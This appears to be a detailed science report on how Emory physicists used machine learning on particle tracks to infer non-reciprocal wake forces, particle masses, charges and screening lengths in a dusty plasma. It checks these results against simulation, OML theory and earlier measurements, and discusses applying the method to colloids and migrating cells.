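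Small changes in charge also distorted the vertical measurements. The electric force holding up a sphere is so strong that a 0.1% to 1% change in the lower sphere's charge could dominate the measurement. The vertical forces between the spheres then appeared repulsive even when the wake was attracting the lower one. The Emory analysis avoids this error because it uses only horizontal motion.

In 2020, Lisin and colleagues still counted direct measurement of wake forces among the important unsolved problems. The Emory study contributed a continuous force curve for any chosen pair in a cloud of unlike, moving spheres, at any heights the recording covers. The team obtained it without first assuming a formula for the pair force or a model of the trap. According to Nemenman, some physicists had expected the asymmetry but had no precise approximation for it.

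### Non-reciprocal forces in a 2026 experiment

An experiment with particles in water shows how much non-reciprocal forces can change the behaviour of a large group. Hara, Okada and colleagues describe it in *Arrested coarsening in active colloidal suspensions driven by nonreciprocal electrohydrodynamic interactions* (2025), published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. They placed a mixture of polystyrene spheres with radii of 1 and 1.5 µm between glass electrodes and applied an alternating voltage of 5 volts, peak to peak, at 1,000 cycles a second.

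The electric field makes water flow around each sphere, and the flow draws other spheres in. The strength of the flow grows roughly as the fourth power of the radius, so a large sphere produces about five times the flow of a small one. In the formula that Hara and colleagues used for their simulations, a large sphere touching a small one pulls on it 3.4 times as strongly as the small one pulls back (calculated here). The moving water carries the momentum missing from the pair, as the ions do in a dusty plasma.

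A touching pair therefore propels itself at an average of about 0.5 µm per second, with the large sphere in front. Single spheres and pairs of equal spheres do not propel themselves.

In a suspension of equal spheres, the particles quickly gathered into crystals and stopped moving, even with the voltage still on. In the mixture, clusters of more than 10,000 particles kept splitting and merging for the full hour of observation. Sumino, one of the physicists, compares the usual outcome to raindrops merging into ever larger drops (Lee, 2026, *Physicists Made 10,000 Particles Defy Newton's Third Law for an Hour*). The unequal forces kept the mixture from settling this way.

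Unequal forces alone were not enough to make clusters split often. Hara and colleagues also simulated pairs in which the small sphere led. These pairs still propelled themselves, but their clusters rarely split. Pairs led by the large sphere tend to point away from one another and pull the cluster apart, while pairs led by the small sphere tend to point inwards and hold it together.

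## Extracting mass and charge, and checking them

The network's curves give reduced forces, so each curve depends on both the force on a sphere and the sphere's mass. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues fitted the screened Coulomb formula to the curves of all the pairs in an experiment at once. They compared the resulting masses with masses calculated from the drag coefficients. They also ran the same analysis on a simulated cloud in which they had chosen every mass and charge.

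### One fit for all the pairs

For each pair, the team set both spheres to a height of 0.03 mm, so that the horizontal forces should be equal and opposite and any difference in charge should come from a difference in size. In the 15-sphere experiment, the lightest spheres usually sit about 0.2 mm above this height and the heaviest about 0.2 mm below it.

The reduced force on sphere i from sphere j is then:

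fᵢⱼ = (Kᵢⱼ / ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λᵢⱼ) × exp(−ρ/λᵢⱼ), with Kᵢⱼ = qᵢqⱼ / 4πε₀mᵢ

This is the screened Coulomb force divided by the mass of sphere i. The team fitted it to the network's curves for separations between 0.3 mm and 1.2 mm, the largest separation at which the network was accurate. They adjusted all the masses, charges and screening lengths together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula and the curves. They did this for each of the ten trained models and averaged the results.

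A single pair would not be enough to find the charges, because its curves depend only on the product of the two. Comparing several pairs separates them:

K₁₂ / K₂₁ = m₂ / m₁

K₁₂ / K₁₃ = q₂ / q₃

The first line gives the mass ratio, as it did for spheres 1 and 3 earlier. The second compares the forces that spheres 2 and 3 exert on sphere 1, so the mass of sphere 1 cancels, leaving the ratio of the charges on spheres 2 and 3. The physicists fit everything numerically and did not write out these ratios. With 15 spheres there are 210 force curves, so the fit uses many such comparisons for each sphere.

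Theory suggests a single screening length for all the spheres, but this did not fit the experiments well. The team instead gave each sphere its own screening length and calculated the value for each pair from those of its two members. For 15 spheres, this gives 45 adjustable parameters, compared with 135 if each of the 105 pairs had a separate screening length. Yu and colleagues state that this method has no basis in physical theory and serves only to limit the number of parameters.

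Even with this freedom, the fitted curves deviate systematically from the network's curves. Yu and colleagues consider the formula a good approximation for spheres at the same height, but not a universal law for all separations. The fitted charges and screening lengths therefore describe the best-fitting formula and can differ somewhat from a sphere's actual charge or the plasma's actual screening.

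### Why the fit needs a mass from outside

The fit gives the ratios of the masses and the ratios of the charges, but not their absolute values. If every mass were a quarter as large and every charge half as large, each product qᵢqⱼ would also be a quarter as large, and every K would stay the same.

Two spheres 0.5 mm apart, each with a mass of 1.65 nanograms and 20,000 elementary charges, would each accelerate at about 220 mm/s² without screening. Two spheres of 0.41 nanograms with 10,000 charges each would accelerate at the same rate, because they have a quarter of the mass and repel each other with a quarter of the force (calculated here). Film of their motion under this repulsion, however long, could not distinguish the two cases.

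The team fixed the scale by requiring the largest spheres to have an average mass of 1.65 nanograms, the manufacturer's figure. Because the diameters have a 2.5% spread, a single sphere's mass could differ from this figure by about 7.5%, but much of the variation cancels in an average over several spheres.

An error in the manufacturer's stated diameter would affect all the spheres equally. Physicists who inspected melamine-formaldehyde spheres under a microscope have found diameters about 10% below the label. If the Emory spheres were that much smaller, their true masses would be 27% lower than the fitted ones, and their true charges 15% lower (these percentages are not in the paper).

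An error in the manufacturer's figure would not affect the two results that conflict with common assumptions, which concern the charge exponent and the screening lengths. The exponent depends on how much the charge grows when the mass doubles, and multiplying all the masses by one constant and all the charges by another does not change this. The screening lengths come from the shape of the curves, which the error would not change either.

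### A second mass from the drag coefficient

Calculating a mass from the drag coefficient takes two steps. Epstein's law, rearranged, gives the diameter in micrometres from the pressure P in pascals and the drag coefficient γ per second:

d = 12.2 P / γ

The mass follows from the volume of a sphere and the density of the plastic, 1,510 kilograms per cubic metre:

m = 1,510 × πd³ / 6, with d in metres and m in kilograms

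At 1 pascal, a drag coefficient of 0.953 per second gives a particle diameter of 12.8 micrometres. That corresponds to a volume of about 1,098 cubic micrometres and a mass of 1.66 nanograms, which is within 1% of the manufacturer's value.

The cube in the second step makes the result sensitive to small errors. Since m is proportional to 1/γ³, an error of 5% in the drag coefficient becomes an error of about 15% in the mass. The table shows this for the three sizes at 1 pascal (calculated here):

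| Diameter (µm) | Drag coefficient (per second) | Mass (ng) | Mass if drag is 5% too high (ng) | Mass if drag is 5% too low (ng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | 1.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 9.46 | 1.29 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 12.8 | 0.95 | 1.66 | 1.43 | 1.93 |

The pressure enters with the same cube, so a gauge that reads 2% too high makes every mass about 6% too large.

The constant 12.2 is a larger source of uncertainty. It depends on how gas atoms bounce off the plastic, described by a coefficient δ. δ is 1 if the atoms bounce off as light does from a mirror, and larger if they leave in random directions. In *Radiation pressure and gas drag forces on a melamine-formaldehyde microsphere*, Liu, Goree and colleagues measured δ for a single sphere in argon. They obtained 1.26 ± 0.13 by pushing the sphere with a laser and 1.44 ± 0.19 from its vertical resonance.

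At room temperature, the constant 12.2 corresponds to a δ of about 1.44. If δ were 1.26, a sphere with a drag coefficient of 0.953 per second would be 11.2 µm across and have a mass of 1.11 nanograms, a third less than with 1.44 (diameter and mass calculated here). The drag coefficient alone therefore gives an uncertain absolute mass. It gives the ratio of two masses more reliably, because an error in δ or the pressure affects all the spheres in an experiment equally and cancels.

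### How well the two masses agree

Yu and colleagues plotted each sphere's mass estimated from drag against its mass estimated from the pair forces. They found "excellent agreement" between the two and concluded that the model infers each term in the equation of motion correctly. Yu also uses this comparison as the main check on the results in his thesis, because the comparison requires only experimental data.

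The two mass estimates could have differed, because the pair network and the drag network have separate weights and nothing in their structure links their outputs. When the mass increases fourfold, the drag coefficient has to fall by a factor of only 1.6, while the two reduced forces in a pair have to differ by a factor of four. If training had put part of the drag into the environmental force, or part of the pair force into the drag, the two estimates would probably differ.

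But the two estimates are not fully independent. Both networks identify a sphere by its average height, so if a chipped sphere floats at the level of an intact one, both estimates can be wrong by a similar amount and still agree. The plot therefore tests whether the two networks found the same relationship between average height and mass, but it does not independently measure each sphere's mass. The networks also trained on the same accelerations, so a tracking error that distorts one estimate can distort the other.

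The manufacturer's figure sets the scale only for the masses from the pair forces, so it does not make the masses from drag match them. However, errors in the sphere size and in δ could cancel. If the largest spheres were 10% smaller than their label and δ were 1.30 instead of 1.44, their drag coefficient would be the one expected for a 12.8 µm sphere. Both methods would then give 1.65 nanograms for spheres with a true mass of 1.2 nanograms (calculated here). The measurements by Liu and colleagues do not exclude a δ of 1.30.

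The comparison can also test whether the forces between unequal spheres at the same height are equal and opposite. A constant 20% difference between the forces would put the mass ratio off by 20%. Since a 20% change in mass changes the drag coefficient by about 6%, the ratio of the two drag coefficients would have to be more accurate than that to reveal the difference.

### Why agreement on mass does not settle the charges

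Yu and colleagues argue that the agreement on mass suggests the fit also found the correct strength of the pair force, and therefore the correct charges. The agreement supports the charges less strongly than the masses, because the mass ratio comes from comparing the two forces within a pair, and the charges cancel in that comparison. An error that affects both forces equally would therefore make the charges wrong without changing the masses.

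As a made-up example, suppose the network overestimates the force between two large spheres by 44% and the force between a large and a small one by 20%, but gets the force between two small ones exactly right. All the mass ratios are still correct, but the fit gives the large spheres 20% too much charge. If the large spheres have four times the mass of the small ones, the charge exponent comes out 0.13 too high.

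The acceleration would stay correct only if the environmental force offset the excess repulsion, and it can do so only partly when the spheres keep changing places. The size of any remaining error is hard to judge from the experiments because nobody measured the charges in another way, so the team used a simulation to assess it.

### A simulated cloud with known answers

The simulation contained 15 spheres whose diameters were drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 10 µm and a standard deviation of 1 µm. The smallest masses Yu and colleagues list are 0.44 and 0.46 nanograms, and the largest are 1.43 and 1.45 nanograms, so the simulated cloud covered a range of masses similar to that in the experiments.

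The simulated spheres moved under gravity, gas drag, an electric field that grew stronger with depth, an inward pull and a swirling push. Small random vertical kicks kept them bobbing about 25 times a second, as in the chamber. The team chose some settings from measurements and adjusted others until the motion looked real.

The simulated particles obeyed both of the common assumptions. Each sphere's charge followed the formula

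q = 2πε₀dV(1 − z/l)

where V is −5 volts and l is 1 mm. At any given height z, the charge is proportional to the diameter, so the true charge exponent is 1/3. A 10 µm sphere has about 17,400 elementary charges at z = 0 and gains 10% of that for every 0.1 mm it sinks (the number of charges is calculated here). The screening length was 0.8 mm for every pair.

The simulation also included ion wakes. The team placed a cloud of positive charge below each sphere, with half the magnitude of the sphere's charge. The pair forces were therefore non-reciprocal, like those in the chamber, and did not exactly follow the formula the team later fitted to them.

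The lightest and heaviest simulated spheres also floated at different levels, about 0.3 mm apart (calculated here from the simulation's settings), compared with 0.4 mm in the 15-sphere experiment. Comparing large and small spheres at the same height was therefore about as difficult as with the real data.

The team passed the tracks, with their added 5 µm errors, through the same training and fitting. Besides the R² of 0.9989, the test gave masses close to the true ones by both methods. The other results were:

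| Quantity | True value | Value found |
|---|---|---|
| Charge exponent | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Charge on a sphere | set by its diameter | 5–10% too low |
| Screening length | 0.80 mm for all pairs | 0.48–0.52 mm |
| K for one pair of small spheres | 103 mm³/s² | 89 mm³/s² |

The charges are low because K is low. K contains the product of two charges, so if K is 14% too low, each charge is about 7% too low. Yu and colleagues also give a K of 97 for the same pair beside their plot of the forces. That value would make each charge only 3% too low.

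The exponent is accurate because the error is similar for all sizes. For a pair of large spheres, the plotted fit gives a K of 64, against a true value of about 69, calculated for this report from the sphere sizes. The fit is about 7% too low, compared with 6% for the small pair in the same plot. With an exponent of 0.31 instead of 0.33, the ratio of the largest charge to the smallest is off by only about 3% across the whole range of masses.

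### Why the screening length came out short

The fitted screening lengths are about 35% to 40% below the true value because of the wakes. Each wake lies almost straight below its sphere, so when two spheres at the same height are close together, each wake pulls the other sphere mostly downwards. When the spheres are further apart, the pull is almost horizontal and cancels more of the repulsion.

If a wake is 0.3 mm below its sphere and has half the sphere's charge, it cancels about 18% of the unscreened repulsion at a separation of 0.3 mm and 46% at 1.2 mm. The wake's depth is assumed, as in the earlier wake calculations, and was not taken from the simulation. The total force therefore falls more steeply with distance than it would from the plasma's screening alone, so the fit gives a shorter screening length.

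The fit gave the wrong screening length, but the error was nearly the same for every pair. The difference between 0.48 and 0.52 mm is about 8%, while the screening lengths from the real experiments differed by almost a factor of three. The analysis also did not turn a true exponent of 1/3 into anything close to 0.80, the highest value found in the experiments. The simulation therefore rules out the simplest objection, that the network and the fit would produce such results even in a plasma that obeyed both assumptions.

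### What the simulation did not test

In the simulation, every wake had the same share of its sphere's charge. In a real sheath, a large sphere might have a relatively stronger or weaker wake than a small one. A simple calculation gives an idea of the consequences. Suppose that the wake is 0.3 mm below each sphere, that the plasma's screening length is 0.8 mm, and that the fitted formula has to match the total force at 0.3 and 1.2 mm:

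| Wake's share of the sphere's charge | Fitted screening length | Error in each charge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.64 mm | 4% too low |
| 50% | 0.54 mm | 6% too low |

This calculation is not in the paper. Wakes that vary with sphere size would therefore make the screening length appear to depend on size, even if the plasma screened all the spheres equally. The effect on the charges is much smaller. If small spheres had the weaker wakes and large spheres had the stronger ones, the charge exponent would fall by only about 0.02 over a fourfold range of mass.

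The calculation covers only pairs of equal spheres. A large and a small sphere would have unequal wakes, which would make the forces between them unequal even at the same height. Because the fit is based on the assumption that these forces are equal, part of the difference would distort the inferred masses.

The simulation could not test Epstein's constant, because the team used the same law to slow the simulated spheres and to calculate their masses. Average height was also an ideal label for each sphere, because diameter alone set its charge and mass. The simulation included no chipped spheres or pairs stuck together. The added position errors were independent from one moment to the next. Averaging handles such errors well, but not a swap of identities that lasts for the rest of a recording.

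The simulation included only forces between pairs of particles. According to the conference abstract by Yu and Burton, the model fails in some conditions because a force depends on more than two particles at once, and the test did not cover those conditions. If such effects grew with the size of the spheres, they could change the fitted charges in a way that would not show up in the simulation.

The published test also used only one true exponent, 1/3, and one set of plasma conditions, whereas the five experiments differed in pressure, number of spheres and mixture of sizes. The test shows that the method recovers an exponent near 1/3 when that is the true value, but not how accurately it would recover 0.6 or 0.8. Researchers could measure that accuracy directly by simulating a larger exponent, or wakes that depend on size. The team has made its code and the simulated tracks public, so other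 groups could run these tests.

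## Comparing charge and screening length with theory

In the fits to the real experiments, the charges followed OML theory in one experiment but not in all five, and the screening length varied between pairs.

### How charge grew with mass

Yu and colleagues fitted a power law to the charges and masses in each experiment. The charge exponent rose with gas pressure, from 0.30 in the 15-sphere experiment at 0.75 pascals to 0.80 in the 18-sphere experiment at 1.20 pascals. The other three experiments, all at 1.00 pascal, gave exponents in between, and the two with 9 and 10 spheres gave the same one.

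From a 0.40-nanogram sphere to a 1.65-nanogram one, OML theory predicts 1.6 times the charge, while an exponent of 0.8 gives 3.1 times.

The lowest exponent agrees with OML theory, since the same analysis gave 0.31 for simulated spheres whose true exponent was 1/3. The experiments at higher pressure disagree with the theory. In autumn 2023, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems* reported a single exponent of 0.74 and called it a "new scaling law". The 2025 paper gives a range of exponents, so 0.74 is not a general constant.

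An exponent of 0.8 would be hard to explain. In the 18-sphere experiment, the large spheres have 2.5 times the mass of the 9.46 µm ones. With this exponent, a large sphere's voltage relative to the plasma would be about 1.5 times that of a small one at the same height. If the small sphere were at −4 volts, the large one would be at about −6 volts, and each unit of its surface would collect only a quarter as many electrons. Because the electron and ion currents have to match, it would also have to collect a quarter as many ions per unit of surface, although its diameter is only 35% greater. (These figures are not in the paper. They assume an electron temperature of 1.5 electronvolts.)

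### What OML theory leaves out

Plasma physicists knew long before 2025 that OML theory is unreliable in the sheath. *Structure and Dynamics of Dust Clusters* (Carstensen, 2013), a doctoral thesis from Kiel University, describes how the sheath differs from the plasma at rest that basic OML theory assumes. Electrons are scarce in the sheath and enter only briefly during each radio-frequency cycle. The expanding sheath accelerates some of them to high energies. The ions stream towards the electrode and sometimes collide with gas atoms.

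These effects can work against each other, since fewer electrons make a particle less negative, while faster ions are harder for it to attract and so make it more negative. Carstensen cites work by Douglass and others in which the combined effects make the voltage most negative at an intermediate height.

The conference abstract *Dust particle charge and screening in the collisional RF plasma sheath* states that OML predictions in the sheath "significantly deviate from reality" because electrons are scarce there and ions drift. Kersten (2008), in *Micro-Particles as Electrostatic Probes for Plasma Sheath Diagnostics*, reports an estimated charge of 25,500 elementary charges for a grain 12.5 µm across in argon at 8 pascals. OML theory gave 32,600, and a model with collisions gave 19,700.

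Most of these effects can explain why OML theory gets the amount of charge wrong in the sheath, but not why the Emory experiment found an exponent above 1/3 at a fixed height. Scarce electrons and fast ions change the current per unit of surface area equally for large and small spheres, so charge remains proportional to diameter. An effect can change the exponent only if it depends on how a sphere's radius compares with some other length, such as the screening length or the distance an ion travels between collisions.

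### Why collisions are an unlikely cause

The exponent rose with pressure, so collisions between ions and gas atoms are the likely cause. When a fast argon ion passes close to an atom, it can take an electron from the atom, becoming a fast neutral atom and leaving a slow ion behind. If this happens near a negatively charged sphere, the slow ion may not have enough energy to escape, so it falls onto the sphere and makes it less negative.

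The region from which a slow ion cannot escape is larger around a larger sphere. If the region's radius grows in proportion to the sphere's, a sphere with twice the diameter has eight times the capture volume but only four times the surface area, so it collects twice as many extra ions per unit of surface. It therefore loses a larger share of its charge than the smaller sphere, and the exponent falls below 1/3. These numbers are a simple illustration, since Yu and colleagues argue only from the larger capture radius. More gas would mean more collisions and an even lower exponent, but the experiments showed the opposite.

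Collisions were also fairly rare. Carstensen and others estimated that an argon ion travels about 1 mm on average between collisions at 4 pascals. Since this distance is inversely proportional to pressure, it would be roughly 3 to 5 mm in the Emory experiments (calculated here), several hundred times the radius of a sphere. Rare collisions can still lower a sphere's charge, because each one near the sphere may cause it to collect an ion that would otherwise have flown past.

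Yu and colleagues conclude that the origin of the discrepancy "remains unclear". In their 2022 study, they expected a sphere's charge to fall as pressure rose, but they could not analyse the trend quantitatively because the electron temperature, the plasma density and the ions' drift speed also changed with the pressure.

### Earlier measurements of charge and size

Other physicists had already measured charges that grew faster than diameter. In *Dependence of the Dust-Particle Charge on Its Size in a Glow-Discharge Plasma* (2001), Fortov, Nefedov and colleagues used a laser beam to push single particles 1.5 to 3 mm out of a dust cloud in neon. As a particle drifted back, the electric force and the gas drag balanced at the moment of greatest speed, and they calculated its charge from that balance. The particles came in three sizes, the largest about seven times as wide as the smallest.

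In 2010, Carstensen, Greiner and Piel measured the charge on pairs of spheres in argon by two methods (*Comparison of non-invasive diagnostics for particle charge and screening length*). They first recorded the pair's small random vibrations for 50 minutes and worked out the charge from the frequencies. Then they rotated the upper electrode, which dragged the gas and the spheres around, and measured how far the centrifugal force pushed the spheres apart. Spheres with a radius of 6 µm had about 20,000 elementary charges by either method, and those with a radius of 10 µm had nearly 60,000.

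Converted from radius to mass, the results are:

| Experiment | Gas and pressure | Charge exponent | Different sizes compared at the same height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortov and colleagues | Neon, 67 Pa | 0.62 | No |
| Fortov and colleagues | Neon, 200 Pa | 0.56 | No |
| Carstensen and colleagues, vibrations | Argon, 4 Pa | 0.67 | No |
| Carstensen and colleagues, rotation | Argon, 4 Pa | 0.74 | No |
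| Yu and colleagues | Argon, 0.75–1.20 Pa | 0.30–0.80 | Yes |

The last column shows the main difference between the Emory measurements and the older ones. At the lower pressure in the neon experiment, the largest particles needed about ten times the electric field that held up the smallest, so they floated in a different part of the plasma. In the Kiel experiment, the larger spheres sat deeper in the sheath. Carstensen and others suggested that they met faster ions there, collected fewer of them and became more negative. That explanation depends on depth, so it cannot account for a high exponent at a single height.

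Fortov and colleagues proposed a different explanation, in which collisions raise the exponent. They cite calculations in which a grain's voltage grows with its size if

a/λ ≥ Tᵢ/ε

where a is the grain's radius, λ the screening length, Tᵢ the ion temperature in electronvolts, and ε the average electron energy. One way to understand this condition is that screening limits how far a grain can attract slow ions. Once the capture region reaches that limit, it hardly grows with the grain. A larger grain then collects fewer extra ions per unit of surface and loses a smaller share of its charge.

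In the Emory plasma, the right-hand side is about 0.018. If the ions screen the spheres as they would in a plasma at rest, with a screening length of 0.24 mm, the left-hand side is 0.017 to 0.027, and collisions could raise the exponent. If the electrons do the screening, over about 1.4 mm, it is at most 0.005, and the argument by Yu and colleagues applies. But even in the extreme case where large and small spheres collect the same total number of ions, the exponent for the sizes in the 18-sphere experiment would reach only about 0.56, again with the small sphere at −4 volts. Collisions alone would therefore not explain 0.80. (These estimates are not from either paper, and the condition was meant for a plasma without a fast ion stream.)

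### Whether large and small spheres met at the same height

The Emory comparison is valuable only if the network learned the forces on large and small spheres at the same height. Yu and colleagues made the comparison at a height of 0.03 mm. In the 15-sphere experiment, the lightest and heaviest spheres were both 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations from their usual heights at this point.

A sphere that bobs with a constant amplitude never moves more than 1.4 standard deviations from its average height. Spheres with the typical spread could reach the common height only when they bobbed more strongly than usual, so there is little training data at that height.

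If training does not separate the effect of height from that of size, the exponent will come out too high. Large spheres usually float lower, where every sphere has more charge. At the network's estimated rate low in the sheath, about 41% per 0.2 mm, charge would roughly double over the 0.39 mm height difference between the lightest and heaviest spheres. A heavy sphere that obeyed OML theory would then appear to have 3.1 times the charge of a light one instead of 1.6 times, and the exponent would be 0.8 (calculated here).

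The measured exponent in the 15-sphere experiment was 0.30, so the network seems to have separated the two effects there. The spheres' average heights support this value. A sphere floats where the upward electric force equals its weight, and the frequency at which it bobs shows how quickly that force grows with depth:

growth of the force per unit depth, as a fraction of the force = (2πf)² / g

For a frequency f of 25 Hz, the force grows by about 29% for every 0.1 mm, and by a factor of 2.7 over 0.39 mm. The heavy sphere weighs 4.1 times as much as the light one. If its lower position accounts for a factor of 2.7, its charge must be about 1.5 times as large, which gives an exponent of 0.31. A 10% error in the frequency would move the exponent to between 0.16 and 0.44, still far below 0.8. This check is not in the paper and does not use the pair forces.

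The 18-sphere experiment is more doubtful because its spheres moved least vertically, with a spread of only 0.033 mm. If its spheres also bobbed at about 25 Hz, the same calculation predicts how far apart the 9.46 µm and 12.8 µm spheres should float:

| True charge exponent | Difference in average height | Distance from each average to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (OML theory) | 0.24 mm | 3.7 standard deviations |
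| 0.80 (fitted value) | 0.07 mm | 1.1 standard deviations |

If the exponent really was 0.80, spheres of different sizes were often at the same height and the comparison is sound. If the spheres obeyed OML theory, those of different sizes almost never were, and a network that confused height with size would have produced an exponent of about 0.8. The average heights would help distinguish these cases, and anyone can calculate them from the public trajectories.

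The method's usual errors are too small to explain the high exponent. In this experiment, the analysis would have to overstate the ratio of the large spheres' charge to the small spheres' charge by about 53% to turn a true exponent of 1/3 into 0.80. In the simulation test, the charges were only 5–10% too low, though the test did not measure how the error grows when the spheres bob less.

The trend with pressure is weak evidence for the same reason. The five experiments covered only three pressures, with one experiment each at the lowest and highest. If the five exponents were in random order, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the lowest fell at the lowest pressure and the highest at the highest pressure. Vertical motion was also greatest at the lowest pressure and least at the highest, so it could explain the two extreme exponents as well as pressure does. But it doesn't explain why the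 experiments with 9 and 10 spheres gave the same exponent, since their vertical spreads were 0.060 and 0.10 mm.

### How the screening length varied

In the 15-sphere experiment, the fitted screening length of a pair of large spheres was almost three times that of a pair of small ones. This difference is easy to see in the force curves. With illustrative screening lengths of 1.2 and 0.4 mm, the force would fall by a factor of 21 for the large pair and 66 for the small pair between separations of 0.3 and 1.2 mm, compared with a factor of 16 without screening.

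Yu and colleagues point to the ion wakes, which the screened Coulomb formula leaves out, and do not conclude that the plasma itself screens large spheres differently. Wakes shorten the fitted screening length, as they did in the simulation, so that length will appear to depend on size if the wakes of large and small spheres differ in strength or extent.

This explanation requires the small spheres to have much stronger wakes relative to their charge than the larger spheres do. Suppose the plasma's own screening length is 1.4 mm and each wake is 0.3 mm below its sphere. A wake with 20% of its sphere's charge gives a fitted screening length of about 1.05 mm, and one with 80% gives 0.46 mm (calculated here by matching the force at 0.3 and 1.2 mm). Even this fourfold difference in wake charge changes the fitted value by a factor of only 2.3.

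Such unequal wakes should also affect the forces between a large and a small sphere. With the same numbers, the push on the small sphere would be 29% stronger than the push on the large one at 0.3 mm and almost three times as strong at 1.2 mm. For spheres 1 and 3, however, the two force curves matched after scaling by a single factor. Sphere 3 had only 2.6 times the mass of sphere 1, and forces are weak at large separations, so comparing the lightest and heaviest spheres would be a better test.

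Another possible cause is that the network did not fully separate the effects of height and particle size. Yu and colleagues found that the screening length increased at the boundary of the sheath. If it is longer at the height where large spheres usually float, such a network would give large spheres a longer screening length at every height.

The charge exponent also depends on how the fit treats the screening length. If the force at 0.5 mm stays the same, reducing the screening length from 1.2 mm to 0.4 mm raises each sphere's fitted charge by about 20%. Fitting the 15-sphere experiment with one screening length for all pairs could therefore raise its exponent from 0.30 to roughly 0.43 (this report's estimate). The closest agreement with OML theory on charge depends partly on dropping the usual assumption that all pairs share one screening length.

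### What was known about screening in the sheath

Yu and colleagues cite an earlier report of the same trend, the measurements that Carstensen, Greiner and Piel made in 2010. The two methods gave these screening lengths:

| Method | Spheres of 6 µm radius | Spheres of 10 µm radius |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrations | 0.49 ± 0.11 mm | 0.86 ± 0.42 mm |
| Rotation | 0.68 ± 0.18 mm | 0.60 ± 0.16 mm |

The earlier measurements by Carstensen and colleagues give the Emory result only slight support. The screening length grew with sphere size only in their vibration measurements, and the error ranges overlap. With the rotation method, it was slightly shorter for the larger spheres. The researchers attributed the differences between the methods to the large uncertainty in the screening length, and they did not present a dependence on size as a finding. Their spheres also floated at different heights.

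Physicists had not agreed on what causes the screening in the sheath. Measured values are often close to the electron Debye length, so some attributed it to the electrons, but *Mode couplings and resonance instabilities in dust clusters* (2014) calls its origin "an open question". Carstensen and others concluded from their own measurements that the ions were mainly responsible. Carstensen gives a formula by Hutchinson that includes both:

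λₛ² = λₑ² / (1 + kTₑ / (kTᵢ + mᵢu²))

Here λₛ is the combined screening length, λₑ is the electron Debye length and u is the speed of the ions. At the minimum speed for entering the sheath, mᵢu² equals kTₑ and λₛ is about 0.7 times λₑ, which would be about 1 mm in the Emory plasma. Like the standard Debye length, λₛ does not depend on any property of the sphere.

The Debye formula also uses an approximation that fails close to a highly charged particle, where it overstates how strongly the ions screen the particle. Carstensen notes that the charge in the screened Coulomb formula can differ from a particle's real charge by 30% for this reason. The error grows with the charge, so some dependence on size is plausible even without wakes, though neither Carstensen nor the Emory team calculated how much.

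### Whether the assumptions have been overturned

Two papers from March 2026 discuss the Emory method without testing its results for charge and screening length. Howe and colleagues, at Auburn and Baylor universities, describe it as a way to obtain the masses and charges of particles and the screening lengths of pairs. Their work used simulated particles, so it could not confirm or contradict the measurements. Wang and colleagues write in a review that dusty plasma physics has no unified "standard model". Burton and Nemenman co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent assessment of their work.

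Emory University presents the results as corrections of "wrong assumptions", though on charge it quotes Nemenman's more cautious statement that the theory is "not quite right". It would be too strong to say that the results overturned OML theory. Its limits in the sheath were already known, and one of the five experiments agrees with its exponent. The highest exponent also comes from the experiment in which large and small spheres were least likely to be at the same height if the theory was right. The university also says that the relationship depends on the plasma's density and temperature, but the paper shows only a trend with gas pressure and does not establish its cause.

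Physicists who use the screened Coulomb formula in the sheath can no longer assume that one screening length will suit every pair of spheres. But the older idea that the plasma's own screening is independent of particle size may still be correct, because the fitted screening length combines that screening with the effect of the wakes.

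## Applying the method to other systems

Yu and colleagues describe their approach as widely applicable to physical and biological systems made of many interacting individuals. To apply it to another system, researchers would need tracks of every individual, motion that puts individuals at many different distances from each other, a label for each individual, a credible equation of motion and an independent check on the result. Colloids (small particles suspended in a liquid) come fairly close to meeting these conditions, which are harder to meet with living cells and flocks of animals.

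### Tracks of every individual

The Emory model adds up the forces from all neighbours. If the camera misses a neighbour, training assigns its force to the environment or to the visible neighbours. The whole dust cloud fitted into one camera's view, but a sheet of cells or a flock may extend beyond the frame. Researchers could then include the individuals near the edge only as neighbours, without fitting the model to their motion.

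Height can matter as much as horizontal position. In a two-dimensional video of the dusty plasma, which would not show height, an upper sphere would appear to sometimes repel and sometimes attract a lower one at the same horizontal separation. Yu wrote in 2024 that programs for tracking cells in three dimensions existed, but most experiments on self-organised cell motion were still two-dimensional.

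### Motion that covers many separations

A flock that holds its formation poses the same problem as a rotating dust crystal, because the distance between each pair stays the same. Colloids can also settle into crystals. The Emory team used a magnet to keep the spheres moving, and other systems need their own way to mix up the arrangement.

Jouneau, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring three-body interactions in cell migration dynamics*, did this for cells with a printed pattern of three square islands joined by two thin bridges, all coated with a protein that cells stick to. For up to 48 hours, they filmed patterns that held exactly three cells. The cells regularly moved from island to island, so the distances between them kept changing. The team collected more than 1,500 hours of tracks for each of two lines of human breast cells, one cancerous and one not.

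### A label for each individual

Average height identifies a dust sphere only because heavier spheres float lower in the sheath. For colloids, a microscope can measure each particle's diameter, which is a better label if the particles differ enough in size. Identical particles need no label, and swapping the identities of two of them does little harm after the moment of the swap.

A cell can grow, change shape or divide during a recording, so a label averaged over the whole recording may describe it poorly. Jouneau and colleagues treated all cells of a line as identical. *Topological flowscape reveals state transitions in nonreciprocal living matter* (2025), a study of starfish embryos, uses separate force functions for two groups of embryos. For animals that look alike, training could find a number for each individual, but only from that animal's own track.

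### The equation of motion

A dust sphere in thin argon keeps moving for about a second after a push. In water, a cell 20 µm across would lose most of its speed in about 20 microseconds (calculated here from the standard formula for drag in a liquid). Its inertia is negligible, and a force sets its velocity instead of its acceleration:

vᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ρ̂ᵢⱼ + fᵢᵉⁿᵛ

Each f is now a force divided by the individual's drag coefficient instead of its mass. The model of the starfish embryos uses forces of this kind and neglects inertia. This helps because calculating velocity requires differentiating the noisy positions only once. But the separate drag network is no longer useful, because the motion depends only on the ratio of force to drag.

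This equation suits passive particles better than crawling cells. A cell tends to keep going in one direction for a while because its internal machinery takes time to reorganise, and this looks like inertia. Jouneau and colleagues therefore fitted an equation for acceleration after all:

dvᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x, v) + σηᵢ(t)

Here x and v are the positions and velocities of all three cells, and η is random noise with strength σ. F is an effective force, which summarises how a cell behaves and need not be a mechanical push.

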